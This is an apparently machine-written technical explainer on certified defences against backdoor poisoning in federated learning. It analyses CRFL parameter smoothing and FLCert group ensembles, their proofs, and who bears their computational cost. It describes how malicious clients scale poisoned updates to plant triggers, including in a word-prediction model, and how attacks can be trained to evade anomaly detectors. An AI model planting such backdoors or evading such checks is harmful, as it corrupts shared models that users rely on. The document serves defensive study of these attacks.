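# Certified robustness and computational cost in defences against backdoor attacks on federated learning

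## Federated learning, backdoors and the meaning of a certificate

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) introduced the term and an algorithm, federated averaging, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still ranks as the most used of its kind. A dishonest participant can plant a hidden behaviour, called a *backdoor*, in the shared model. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that tampering within a stated limit cannot change a given prediction. These proofs often take a lot of computing power, and many of the devices in federated learning have little to spare.

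### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ a central server picks some of the participants, the *clients*, and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights, $w_t$. Each chosen client $i$ trains the model on its own $n_i$ examples, usually passing over them several times, and arrives at its own version $w_{t+1}^i$. It sends back the difference between the two, its *update*. The server then averages the updates, and clients with more data count for more:

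$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} p_i\,(w_{t+1}^i - w_t), \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen for the round, and the shares $p_i$ add up to one. The result goes to the next set of clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives order-of-magnitude figures for phones of 500 to 10,000 rounds to train a model, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round.

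Federated learning keeps training examples on the client because they may be private photos or everything a person types, including passwords. The server therefore cannot check whether a client labelled its data honestly or followed the prescribed training. Often the server cannot see the individual updates either. An update can leak information about the data behind it, so large deployments add *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of many clients' updates. Google uses it to train language models for its phone keyboard (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Learning in Practice*). Without secure aggregation, the server can inspect each update (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*), and many defences depend on this inspection.

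### How a few clients plant a backdoor

*Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection* (Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who puts a small cartoon sticker on pictures of traffic signs and labels those pictures "speed limit". A model trained on them classifies ordinary signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with the same sticker as a speed limit sign. Tests on clean pictures therefore don't reveal the backdoor.

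The sticker is the *trigger*. Researchers measure the attack by its *attack success rate*, the share of trigger-carrying inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label. The attacker wants a high success rate with accuracy on all other inputs unchanged. A trigger can also be a natural feature of the object in the picture, so that nobody has to alter the picture when the model is in use. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to label cars with such a feature, for example a racing stripe, as birds.

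A dishonest client can overcome the averaging because it reports its own update and the formula doesn't limit that update's size. If a hundred clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, each has a share $p_i$ of 0.01, so an unscaled poisoned update moves the shared model only a hundredth of the way towards the attacker's model. If the client multiplies its update by a factor $\gamma$, the update's weight becomes $p_i\gamma$. With $\gamma = 100$ the weight is 1, and the new shared model is roughly the attacker's model plus the averaged changes of the honest clients, which partly cancel one another.

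In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to reach a 50% success rate on the backdoor, while an attacker who could only poison training data needed 400. One malicious client selected in a single round could raise the success rate to 100% immediately after that round. Secure aggregation helps the attacker because the server receives only the sum of the updates and cannot detect an unusually large one or trace it to its sender.

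### What a certificate proves

A *certificate* is a proof, for one test input, that the predicted label would stay the same under any attack within a stated limit. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a compact definition. Treat training and prediction as one procedure $g$, which takes a set of training data $D$ and an input $x$ and returns a label. The prediction is robust if

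$$g(D', x') = g(D, x) \quad \text{for every permitted } (D', x')$$

where $D'$ and $x'$ are the data and the input after the attacker has altered them. Everything hangs on the word "permitted". Rose and Oprea set four separate limits: how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far each example's features may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move.

In federated learning, the limit may also apply to whole clients. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, offer certificates at the level of features, examples and clients. The feature-level certificate covers any backdoor pattern smaller than a *certified radius*, where size is the distance between the clean training example and the altered one. The radius holds for a given number of attackers, share of poisoned examples and factor $\gamma$, and it shrinks as any of these grows. *CRFL* also assumes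 that all the attackers strike only once, in the same round. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) instead limits the number of malicious clients. It guarantees that a prediction stays the same if up to $m^*$ clients change their data and updates arbitrarily, in every round, and it calls $m^*$ the *certified security level*. A radius and a security level are in different units, so readers cannot rank two defences by comparing one with the other.

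*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the term "backdoor robustness" only for proofs that cover changes to the training data and the test input together, and points out that some earlier certificates do not cover the joint change. Those certificates still offer some protection. If a certificate for the training data alone is issued for the picture of the stop sign with its sticker, it proves that the poisoned model gives that picture the same label as a model trained on clean data would. The planted backdoor therefore does not change the label, but the clean model might still misread the stickered sign. A joint certificate proves that the poisoned model gives the stickered sign the same label as the clean model gives the bare one, provided the sticker is small enough to fall within the certified limit. The training-data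 certificate is sufficient for the racing stripe example, because the attacker does not alter the test picture.

What stays fixed under a certificate is a single prediction. The weights of the model may change, and so may its answers to other inputs. Nor does a fixed prediction have to be a correct one: a model that takes a particular cat for a dog can have a perfectly valid certificate for "dog". For this reason researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given attack size. For $m$ test inputs with true labels $y_j$, predictions $c_j$ and certified radii $R_j$, certified accuracy at attack size $r$ is

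$$\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,j : c_j = y_j \text{ and } R_j \ge r\,\}$$

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 test inputs right, and 60 of the 100 have a radius of at least $r$. If the model gets 55 of those 60 right, its certified accuracy at $r$ is 55%. The *certified rate* counts all 60, whether or not the model gets them right, so it is 60%. The certified rate is always at least as high as the certified accuracy, and sometimes much higher.

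Many certificates also hold only with a certain probability. The usual construction replaces one model by a vote among many randomised ones, and the proof needs to know how large the majority would be if one could count every possible vote. Nobody can count them all, so one draws a sample and allows for error. Xie and colleagues draw $M = 1000$ noisy copies of the model and accept an error tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.001. The allowance they subtract from the observed share of the winning label is

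$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2M}}$$

which comes to about 0.06. If 70% of the copies vote for a label, the proof may rely on 64%. Halving the allowance takes four times as many copies. This is where much of the expense of certification comes from: a thin sample leaves a wide allowance, and a wide allowance eats up the radius or leaves no certificate at all. The tolerance also applies to each input separately. Across 10,000 certified inputs, a tolerance of 0.001 leaves room for about ten false certificates on average.

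A low attack success rate, unlike a certificate, is evidence only about the attacks that were tested. If a defence brings the rate down from 90% to 5% in tests where the trigger is a plus sign in the corner of the image, it may still fail against a different trigger or an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, included the evasion of anomaly detectors in the attacker's training objective, and the resulting updates got past fairly sophisticated detectors. A certificate covers every attack within its stated limit, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

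However, the proof can be sound but of little use if the limit is so small that a real attacker could easily exceed it. A certified accuracy of 55% also does not mean that an attacker would succeed on the other 45% of inputs. The model gets some of those wrong anyway, and on others it may be robust even though the proof technique was too weak to show it.

### Where the cost can fall

To call a defence expensive is to leave out who pays. There are at least five places where the bill can land.

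| Cost | What it consists of | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Client computation | Training on the device, and the memory this takes | Each round in which the client takes part |
| Communication | The model sent out, the update sent back | Each round in which the client takes part |
| Server training | Combining updates, and running any additional training jobs | Throughout training |
| Model storage | Every model or noisy copy that prediction requires | As long as the model is in use |
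| Computation per prediction | The number of times a model must run on one input | At every prediction, indefinitely |

These resource demands do not trade off freely against one another. *Efficient Federated Finetuning of Tiny Transformers with Resource-Constrained Devices* (2024) treats memory, upload and computation per round as three separate budgets, and a device can take part only if the training job fits within all of them, so a phone with plenty of bandwidth but too little memory is excluded. For the last two rows of the table, it also matters where prediction happens, which discussions of federated learning tend to pass over. If the server answers every query, a data centre can run the vote among a thousand copies of the model. If the finished model runs on the phone, as a keyboard's word predictor may well do, the phone has to store and run all the copies itself.

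Which overhead matters most depends on the deployment. *Cross-device* federated learning works with very many weak clients, such as phones and sensors; Avent and colleagues put the upper end at ten billion. Only a fraction are available at any time, 5% or more of those in a round typically drop out, and a given phone will probably take part only once in a training task. Phones train only when they are idle, have enough power and are on an unmetered connection. According to *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), rounds also have a fixed length, and the server leaves out clients that take too long. A defence that doubles the work on the device may therefore exclude the slowest devices entirely, so that the model learns nothing from their data.

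Network speed used to be the main constraint on federated learning on phones. In 2016 McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less and considered computation essentially free by comparison for many models. One of their image classifiers had about 1.7 million weights. At four bytes per weight, that is under 7 MB, which takes about seven seconds to upload at 1 MB per second. A model with a billion weights would take over an hour. Daly and colleagues report that computation and memory on the device have since become the main bottleneck for large models, and that in practice cross-device systems reliably train only models with millions of weights. Claims about what phones can handle should therefore specify whether the limit is upload speed, computation or memory.

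*Cross-silo* federated learning joins a few organisations, between two and a hundred according to *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026), each of which is expected to stay for the entire training. They have their own servers, are nearly always reachable, and can store information between rounds. Repeated training can therefore be considered here, unlike on phones. However, the models can run to gigabytes, and *Scalable federated machine learning with FEDn* (2021) notes that both computation and communication can still be limited.

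Wilkerson and colleagues write, in a single sentence, that three methods improve robustness but that the computation they require limits their use where resources are constrained. This criticism is common in the literature. The three methods are weight smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of one model; group ensembles, in which models trained on different groups of clients vote; and adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to make the current model fail. Wilkerson and colleagues classify all three as certified robustness, although adversarial training usually provides no proof of robustness to backdoors. Their timing comparison includes none of the three, so they support the claim only by reasoning about how the methods work.

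Wilkerson and colleagues say that certified methods need several inference passes and that adversarial training needs a computationally heavy inner loop of optimisation. Repeated inference adds no work for a phone that only trains. The inner loop adds work for clients during training, but the finished model takes no more computation to run than any other. Xie and colleagues object that group ensembles require training hundreds of models. The relative importance of these three burdens would differ between a hospital network and a fleet of phones. An objection to computational demands might therefore be right about one method in one setting and wrong about another, so each burden has to be examined separately.

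## Adding noise to the weights of one model

Xie and colleagues' defence, Certifiably Robust Federated Learning (CRFL), trains a single model, as ordinary federated learning does, and gets its certificate from random noise. The server adds noise to the weights in every round of training. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the finished model, and the copies vote on each input. This is the weight smoothing mentioned earlier, which Xie and colleagues call *parameter smoothing*.

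If attackers can change their data only a little, the poison moves the model's weights only a little. When the noise is large compared with that movement, it is nearly impossible to tell whether a noisy copy came from the poisoned model or from the clean model that honest training would have produced. Noisy copies of the two models must therefore vote in nearly the same way, so a clear majority among one model's copies is also a majority among the other's.

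### Clipping and noise in each round

A round starts in the usual way. The clients train, and the server averages their updates into new weights $w_t$. The server then *clips* these weights:

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{\rho_t}(w_t) = \frac{w_t}{\max(1, \|w_t\|/\rho_t)}$$

Here $\|w_t\|$ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and $\rho_t$ is a limit that the server sets. If the vector is longer than the limit, the server shrinks all the weights by the same factor. The limit applies to the whole model, so it does not stop a client from sending an oversized update. Next the server adds noise:

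$$\tilde w_t = \mathrm{Clip}_{\rho_t}(w_t) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I)$$

The server adds a separate random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, to every weight. The clients start the next round from the noisy model $\tilde w_t$. After the last round, $T$, the server clips the weights but adds no noise.

These steps add very little computation compared with the training itself. Clients do the same work in each round as before and send messages of the same size, while the server computes one length and draws one random number per weight. If the noise slows learning, the clients have to train for more rounds, but the method doesn't require a second training run. The server works only on the averaged model, not on individual clients' updates, so CRFL should be compatible with secure aggregation.

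### The vote

For prediction, the server draws noise $M$ more times and makes $M$ copies of the final model, $\tilde w_T^k = \mathrm{Clip}_{\rho_T}(w_T) + \epsilon_T^k$. Each copy classifies the input, and the label with the most votes wins. The certificate concerns an idealised version of this vote, in which one could count every possible draw of the noise:

$$h_s(w; x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon}\,[\,h(w + \epsilon; x) = c\,]$$

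where $h$ is the ordinary classifier and $c$ runs over the labels. The $M$ copies are a sample from this ideal vote. Let $\hat p_A$ be the observed share of the winning label and $\hat p_B$ that of the runner-up. The allowance for sampling error from the previous section, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2M)}$, comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true value. The server subtracts this margin from the winner's share, which gives $\underline{p_A}$, and adds it to the runner-up's, which gives $\overline{p_B}$.

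If $\underline{p_A}$ does not exceed $\overline{p_B}$, the server abstains and returns neither a label nor a certificate. With 1,000 copies and an error tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.001, this happens whenever the winner leads by less than about 12 percentage points.

The paper prints the margin with $N$ in place of $M$, which must be a typo because $N$ is its symbol for the number of clients. With 20 clients the margin would be 0.42, and even a vote of 70% against 10% would not be certified.

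### Why the label stays the same

The proof compares two training runs that are identical until round $t_{\text{adv}}$, when $R$ attackers poison their data in one run but not the other. Xie and colleagues first show that the two final models are close, and then that close models have the same majority.

Closeness starts with a single poisoned example. Let $\delta$ be the change that the attacker makes to it, and let $L_Z$ be a constant such that the change shifts the example's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights, by at most $L_Z\|\delta\|$. If a share $q_i/n_i$ of the attacker's examples is poisoned, the client's average gradient shifts by at most that share of $L_Z\|\delta\|$. Over $\tau_i$ local training steps with learning rate $\eta_i$, the poisoned local model drifts away from the clean one by at most $2\eta_i\tau_i\frac{q_i}{n_i}L_Z\|\delta\|$. The attacker multiplies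 its update by $\gamma_i$, and the server gives it the weight $p_i$. For one attacker, the two averaged models are therefore at most this far apart:

$$d = 2\,p_i\gamma_i\tau_i\eta_i\frac{q_i}{n_i}L_Z\|\delta\|$$

Clipping cannot increase this distance. After the server adds noise, each run has a distribution of possible models, and the centres of the two distributions are at most $d$ apart. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from samples. It is zero when they are identical, and it is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres $d$ apart. In the rounds after the attack, both runs apply the same random procedure to their models, which cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart.

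The remaining step goes from the divergence to the vote. To change the winner, an attacker has to shift enough of the cloud for the runner-up to catch up, and one can calculate the smallest divergence at which this is possible:

$$-\ln\!\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose one label has 70% of the ideal vote and the runner-up has 10%. The smallest divergence that could produce a tie is about 0.316, which would leave each label with about 36%. If the divergence between the two clouds is smaller than that, the same label wins in both.

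The server cannot know whether its model is poisoned, so Xie and colleagues treat it as poisoned. They measure the vote on this model and prove that the clean model would have given the same label.

Requiring the first quantity to stay below the second, and solving for the size of the change, gives the certified radius:

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{\underline{p_A}} - \sqrt{\overline{p_B}}\right)^2\right)\sigma_{t_{\text{adv}}}^2}{2R\,L_Z^2\,\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left(p_i\gamma_i\tau_i\eta_i\frac{q_i}{n_i}\right)^2\,\prod_{t=t_{\text{adv}}+1}^{T}\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma_t}\right)-1\right)}}$$

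A clearer vote and more noise in the attack round increase the certified radius. If the attackers are identical, doubling their number halves the radius, as does doubling the scaling factor, the number of local steps, the learning rate or the share of poisoned examples. If all $N$ clients hold equal amounts of data, each $p_i$ is $1/N$, so a larger federation tolerates a larger change from the same number of attackers.

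The default experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 20 clients and one attacker. The attacker poisons 5% of its examples, takes 30 local steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and scales its update by 10. The noise level is 0.01, and $L_Z$ is about 4.1. If the clients hold equal shares of data and the vote among 1,000 copies is 70% against 10%, the radius is about 0.96.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1. The certificate in this example covers patterns slightly weaker than that. The attackers' pattern in the experiments had size 0.1, which is well inside the radius but very faint. A plus sign made of five white pixels on a black background has size 2.24, far outside the radius.

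The scaling factor matters just as much, and the attacker chooses it. If the attacker scales by 100 and the vote stays the same, the radius falls to 0.096, and the certificate no longer covers even the faint pattern. A server that issues certificates can measure the vote, but it has to assume values for $\gamma_i$, the number of attackers and the share of data they poison, because it cannot measure them.

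### Clean rounds after the attack

The last factor in the formula, the long product, is supposed to account for honest training after the attack. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After clipping, any two models are at most $2\rho_t$ apart. If the noise is wide enough that the distributions around even such distant models overlap, the factor $2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1$ is noticeably below 1, and every clean round shrinks the divergence. Xie and colleagues note that the radius would then grow without limit as training continues.

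In practice the factor is 1. In *FLCert*, which proposes a group ensemble instead, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran CRFL with $\rho = 15$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, which they gave as its default settings. The ratio $\rho/\sigma$ is then 1,500, and the factor differs from 1 only after more than 488,000 decimal places. Xie and colleagues themselves used a lower limit on MNIST, $2 + 0.1t$ in round $t$, but the ratio is still 310 in the first round after the attack, and the factor differs from 1 only after more than 20,000 decimal places.

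Xie and colleagues found that longer training did not raise the largest certified radius, and they attributed this to numerical problems in computing $\Phi$. Exact arithmetic would not help, because the true product is also effectively 1. They advise keeping the ratio below the point where its effect disappears. At a ratio of 2, fifty clean rounds would roughly triple the radius, but the noise on each weight would be half as large as the longest permitted weight vector. A linear model for MNIST has 7,840 weights, so the noise over all of them would be about 44 times as long as that vector and would erase everything the model had learned.

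Later clean rounds add nothing to the proof, although they seem to help the model. Xie and colleagues trained a clean and a poisoned model side by side and found that the distance between them shrank in the rounds after the attack. Certified accuracy also rose with longer training, which they attribute to a better model producing a clearer vote.

### How many copies the proof needs

The number of copies affects the radius only through the margin for sampling error, but the effect is large. The table continues the MNIST example. The second to fifth columns assume that 70% of the copies vote for the winner and 10% for the runner-up. The last column gives the radius when the copies are unanimous, which is the largest radius any input can get.

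| Copies $M$ | Margin | Shares the proof can use | Radius | Part of the exact radius | Radius if unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.51 and 0.29 | 0.42 | 33% | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.96 | 75% | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.68 and 0.12 | 1.17 | 91% | 2.62 |
| Every possible draw | 0 | 0.70 and 0.10 | 1.29 | 100% | No limit |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 more than doubles the radius. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only about a fifth to the radius and requires 9,000 more runs of the model for every prediction. With 1,000 copies, even a unanimous vote could not certify any input against the five-pixel plus sign.

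Close votes require even more copies. If the winner has 50% and the runner-up 40%, the server needs at least 1,382 copies before it can issue any certificate. Lowering the error tolerance $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.00001 at the same margin requires only about two thirds more copies. In tests by Xie and colleagues, more copies likewise gave a larger radius, while certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the tolerance.

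The server draws the copies once and uses them for every input, so an unlucky draw can produce false certificates for many inputs at once. The tolerance still limits the average number of false certificates.

### Who pays for the vote

Parameter smoothing demands too much computation for prediction, as its critics say, but not for training. Xie and colleagues have the server run the $M$ passes for each input.

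The experiments used tiny models, so the burden was light. One pass through a linear model for MNIST takes 7,840 multiplications, so a vote among 1,000 copies takes fewer than eight million. Together the copies occupy about 31 MB at four bytes per weight. With an image classifier of 1.7 million weights, they would occupy almost 7 GB, and with a billion weights, 4 TB. The server could save space by storing one model and the random seeds, but it would have to regenerate the noise for each vote, and the number of passes would be the same. For a phone that makes its own predictions offline, a thousand passes per input is a serious obstacle, even with a model it can easily train.

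Other defences based on smoothing put the noise in a different place. In *input smoothing*, one model classifies many noisy versions of the test input. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cert-SSB*, give its certified radius as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With votes of 70% and 10%, this comes to about 0.9 times the noise level. The formula bounds how far someone can alter the test input of a finished model without changing the prediction. It does not account for training, so it offers no protection if the model itself is poisoned.

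Xie and colleagues point out that input smoothing needs fresh noise for each test input, whereas CRFL reuses the same noisy copies of the model. For the 5,000 MNIST images they certified, CRFL therefore draws noise 1,000 times instead of five million. But drawing noise takes little computation compared with running the model, and both methods need five million passes through a model. Input smoothing may even be faster, since it can send a thousand noisy images through one set of weights as a single batch, while CRFL has to load a thousand sets of weights.

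CRFL has a clearer advantage over RAB, a defence for centralised training that also certifies against backdoors. RAB trains $M$ models on $M$ noisy versions of the training data, whereas CRFL trains one model and makes noisy copies of it afterwards. In federated learning, this saves a lot of time and battery power for the clients, which do the training.

### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on MNIST, EMNIST (which adds letters to MNIST's digits) and LOAN, a table of loans from the company Lending Club. They split the LOAN data among clients by US state, so each client's data had a different distribution. On all three datasets they used multi-class logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights.

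| | MNIST | EMNIST | LOAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10 | 47 | 9 |
| Training examples | 60,000 | 697,932 | 1,446,827 |
| Clients | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Poisoned share of the attacker's data | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Scaling factor | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Local steps per round | 30 | 70 | 143 |
| Round of the attack | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The attacker added a small pattern to the pictures and changed their label to the digit 0. In the loan data, the attacker raised the values of two features about overdue accounts and relabelled the loans as fully paid but outside the credit policy. The tests used one attacker, except those on the number of attackers.

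In line with the formula, more attackers, a larger share of poisoned examples and a larger scaling factor all reduced the certified radius, and more clients increased it. Certified accuracy behaved much the same on test pictures with the trigger as on clean ones. When the server replaced plain averaging with RFA, an aggregation rule that gives outlying updates less weight, the radii became much larger because the attacker's share $p_i$ became very small. Xie and colleagues suggest using the radius to compare aggregation rules. But their proof assumes fixed shares that are the same in the clean and the poisoned run, while RFA sets the shares according to the updates it receives. The radii under RFA are therefore better used for comparison than as certificates.

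As the noise in training increased, the server could certify a larger radius, meaning larger changes to the data, but the model classified fewer inputs correctly. Xie and colleagues plot this loss for all three datasets but do not give a figure for it. The additional noise in the final vote did little harm to accuracy, so most of the loss comes from training, while most of the computation happens during prediction. The trade-off became worse with later attacks. Noise strong enough to stop the attack in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

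### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. With such a loss, a small enough training step never pushes two models further apart, so the distance between the poisoned and clean models grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Logistic regression meets this condition, but neural networks do not. In a neural network, a small initial difference can multiply with each step, so the bound on the distance fails. One can still add noise to a neural network, count the votes and calculate a radius from the formula, but that radius is no longer proven.

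Xie and colleagues also call the efficient computation of the constant $L_Z$ for general neural networks an open question. For logistic regression they derive $L_Z = \sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the clipping limit. Their derivation treats each input as a vector of length at most 1, although they mention only scaling the features to values between 0 and 1. An image with 25 fully white pixels has length 5, and a handwritten digit usually covers more pixels than that. Repeating the derivation with length 5 raises the constant in the MNIST example from about 4.1 to 16 and shrinks the radius to about a quarter of its published value. So unless the images were also scaled to length at most 1, the published radii are too large.

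The same derivation compares two examples with the same label. Backdoor attackers also change the label, and they did so in the experiments, but the reported size of the change counts only the features. These radii establish that training on the same examples with the same labels, but without the pattern, would lead to the same prediction. The general theorem can also cover changed labels, given a constant that accounts for them.

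The clean run in the proof is also slightly artificial, because the future attackers send honest updates but still multiply them by $\gamma_i$. Xie and colleagues argue that this is harmless, since it amounts to a higher learning rate for those clients.

The assumption that all attackers strike only once, in the same round, is more restrictive. Xie and colleagues suggest handling attacks at regular intervals by applying the argument to each interval in turn. But because clean rounds reduce the divergence bound by practically nothing, the bounds from successive attacks would add up. They also assume that every client takes part in every round, which suits a group of hospitals better than a large network of phones.

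Cao and colleagues object to CRFL's limit on how much a client's data can be changed. A malicious client can change its data as much as it likes, and it need not follow the one attack that CRFL was built for. They conclude that a single such client reduces CRFL's certified accuracy to 0, and they show this value for all five of their datasets. A certified accuracy of 0 means only that CRFL can no longer guarantee any of its predictions.

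CRFL's mathematics supports the objection. If a client can send anything, only clipping limits the damage, and it allows the clean and poisoned models to be $2\rho$ apart. With a clipping limit of $\rho = 3$ and a noise level of 0.01, the divergence could reach 180,000, while a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies can tolerate about 0.75.

Xie and colleagues certify robustness only against attackers who make bounded changes to their data and scale their updates by no more than a stated factor, so they do not claim to withstand such a client. An attacker of the kind they cover could be an organisation with trustworthy training software whose data someone has tampered with. The software would not scale the update, so $\gamma_i$ would be 1, and the radius in the MNIST example would rise from 0.96 to 9.6. But the theorem allows for an attack in only one round, and a client with tampered data would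 normally train on them in every round it joins.

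## Voting among models trained on separate groups of clients

CRFL cannot certify a model if a client can send arbitrary updates. Group ensembles assume that malicious clients can do this. The server splits the clients into groups, trains a separate model in each group, and has the finished models vote on every input. A malicious client can corrupt the model of any group it belongs to, but not the other models.

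*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* introduced the idea in 2021 as *ensemble federated learning*. The server draws the groups at random, and on MNIST the method reached a certified accuracy of 88% with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious. Cao and colleagues renamed this version FLCert-P in FLCert and added FLCert-D, whose groups do not overlap. Each group can train with any federated learning algorithm, including plain federated averaging. Unlike CRFL's theorem, the proofs cover neural networks, because they do not depend on the shape of the loss.

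### Groups that do not overlap

FLCert-D divides the $n$ clients into $N$ groups by hashing their user IDs. A hash function turns an ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same ID, and this number determines the client's group. Nothing a client sends during training can move it or any other client to a different group.

Suppose the training happens twice, once with every client honest and once with $m$ of them malicious. A group without a malicious client receives the same updates both times. If the server also fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights, that group ends up with the same model and casts the same vote. Each malicious client belongs to only one group, so at most $m$ votes can differ. In the worst case they all move from the winner to the runner-up, and each move shrinks the lead by two. The certified security level, the number of malicious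 clients that a prediction can withstand, is therefore

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{v_A - v_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the votes for the winner and its closest rival. The term $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 if it would go to the winner.

With 500 groups, suppose 420 models vote for one label, 60 for the runner-up and 20 for various others. If 179 malicious clients each switch one vote from the winner to the runner-up, the winner still leads by 241 to 239. With 180, the two labels tie at 240. FLCert-D breaks ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed order, so $m^*$ is 180 if that label is the winner and 179 if it is the runner-up.

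Because the server counts every vote, this certificate has no error tolerance. It holds whatever the malicious clients do, even if they coordinate. As with CRFL, the server can issue it without knowing whether its models are already poisoned. The certificate guarantees that, if at most $m^*$ clients were malicious, honest training would have given the same label.

The proof treats any group with a malicious client as entirely compromised, even if the group has fifty members and an aggregation rule that would have contained the attack. Like any certificate that covers only the training data, it also does not establish whether an honestly trained ensemble would correctly classify a stop sign with a sticker on it.

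The same reasoning works for outputs other than labels. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) applies it to agents that learn how to act from rewards. The models vote as before when the agent chooses from a list of actions. If the action is a quantity, such as how hard to push, the models rarely give exactly the same answer, so the server takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the answers. An attacker can then shift the action slightly, but by no more than a proven limit, as long as there are fewer malicious agents than half the number of groups.

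### Groups drawn at random

In FLCert-P, every group has $k$ clients, and a client can belong to several groups or to none. The certificate applies to an ideal vote with one model for every possible group of $k$ clients. No server could train all of these models. With 100 clients and groups of 10, there are $1.73 \times 10^{13}$ possible groups, and training one model per second would take about 550,000 years.

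The server instead trains a model on each of $N$ randomly drawn groups and estimates the ideal vote from their votes. It uses *Clopper–Pearson bounds*, which are calculated from the exact probability of each vote count. The winner's lower bound is the smallest true vote share at which the probability of getting at least as many votes as it received exceeds the error tolerance. These bounds are usually tighter than the Hoeffding allowance in CRFL. For 420 votes out of 500 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the lower bound is about 0.77, compared with 0.74 from Hoeffding's inequality.

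The share of groups that contain none of the $m$ malicious clients is $\binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. All other groups may switch from the winner to the runner-up. The label is safe if the winner's lead exceeds twice their share:

$$\underline{p_A} - \overline{p_B} > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

The certified security level is the largest $m$ that satisfies this condition. With 1,000 clients in groups of two, 100 malicious clients appear in 19% of all possible pairs, so the winning label has to lead by more than 38 percentage points.

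The table compares the two variants for 1,000 clients and 500 models, with $k = 2$ for FLCert-P. The last column assumes an error tolerance of 0.001, divided equally among ten labels.

| Vote | FLCert-D | FLCert-P with exact shares | FLCert-P with 500 sampled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 to 60 | 179 or 180 | 199 | about 160 |
| 500 to 0 | 249 or 250 | 292 | about 279 |

If the server knew the exact vote shares, FLCert-P would tolerate more malicious clients than FLCert-D. When all possible pairs of clients vote, some pairs contain two malicious clients, and the attacker gets only one vote for both. In FLCert-D, the malicious clients may all land in different groups and change one vote each. But FLCert-P has to allow for sampling error, and with a vote of 420 to 60, this allowance outweighs the advantage. FLCert-P tolerates more malicious clients than FLCert-D only when nearly all the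 models agree.

### What the training asks of each client

Fang and Chen object to ensembles for much the same reason as Xie and colleagues. They tested their backdoor attack on seven defences but left out the 2021 ensemble because it needs hundreds of models and is "computationally challenging in practical use". Cao and colleagues, however, maintain that an ensemble need not burden clients any more than ordinary federated learning does.

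They count the rounds in which a client trains. If the server picks a share $\beta$ of the clients in each of $T$ rounds, the average client trains in $\beta T$ rounds. For example, if the server picks 10% of the clients in each of 200 rounds, the average client trains in 20 rounds. For an ensemble, let $\beta_e$ be the share of a group's members that train in each round, and $T_e$ the number of rounds used to train each group's model.

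| | One global model | FLCert-D | FLCert-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that a client helps to train, on average | 1 | 1 | $kN/n$ |
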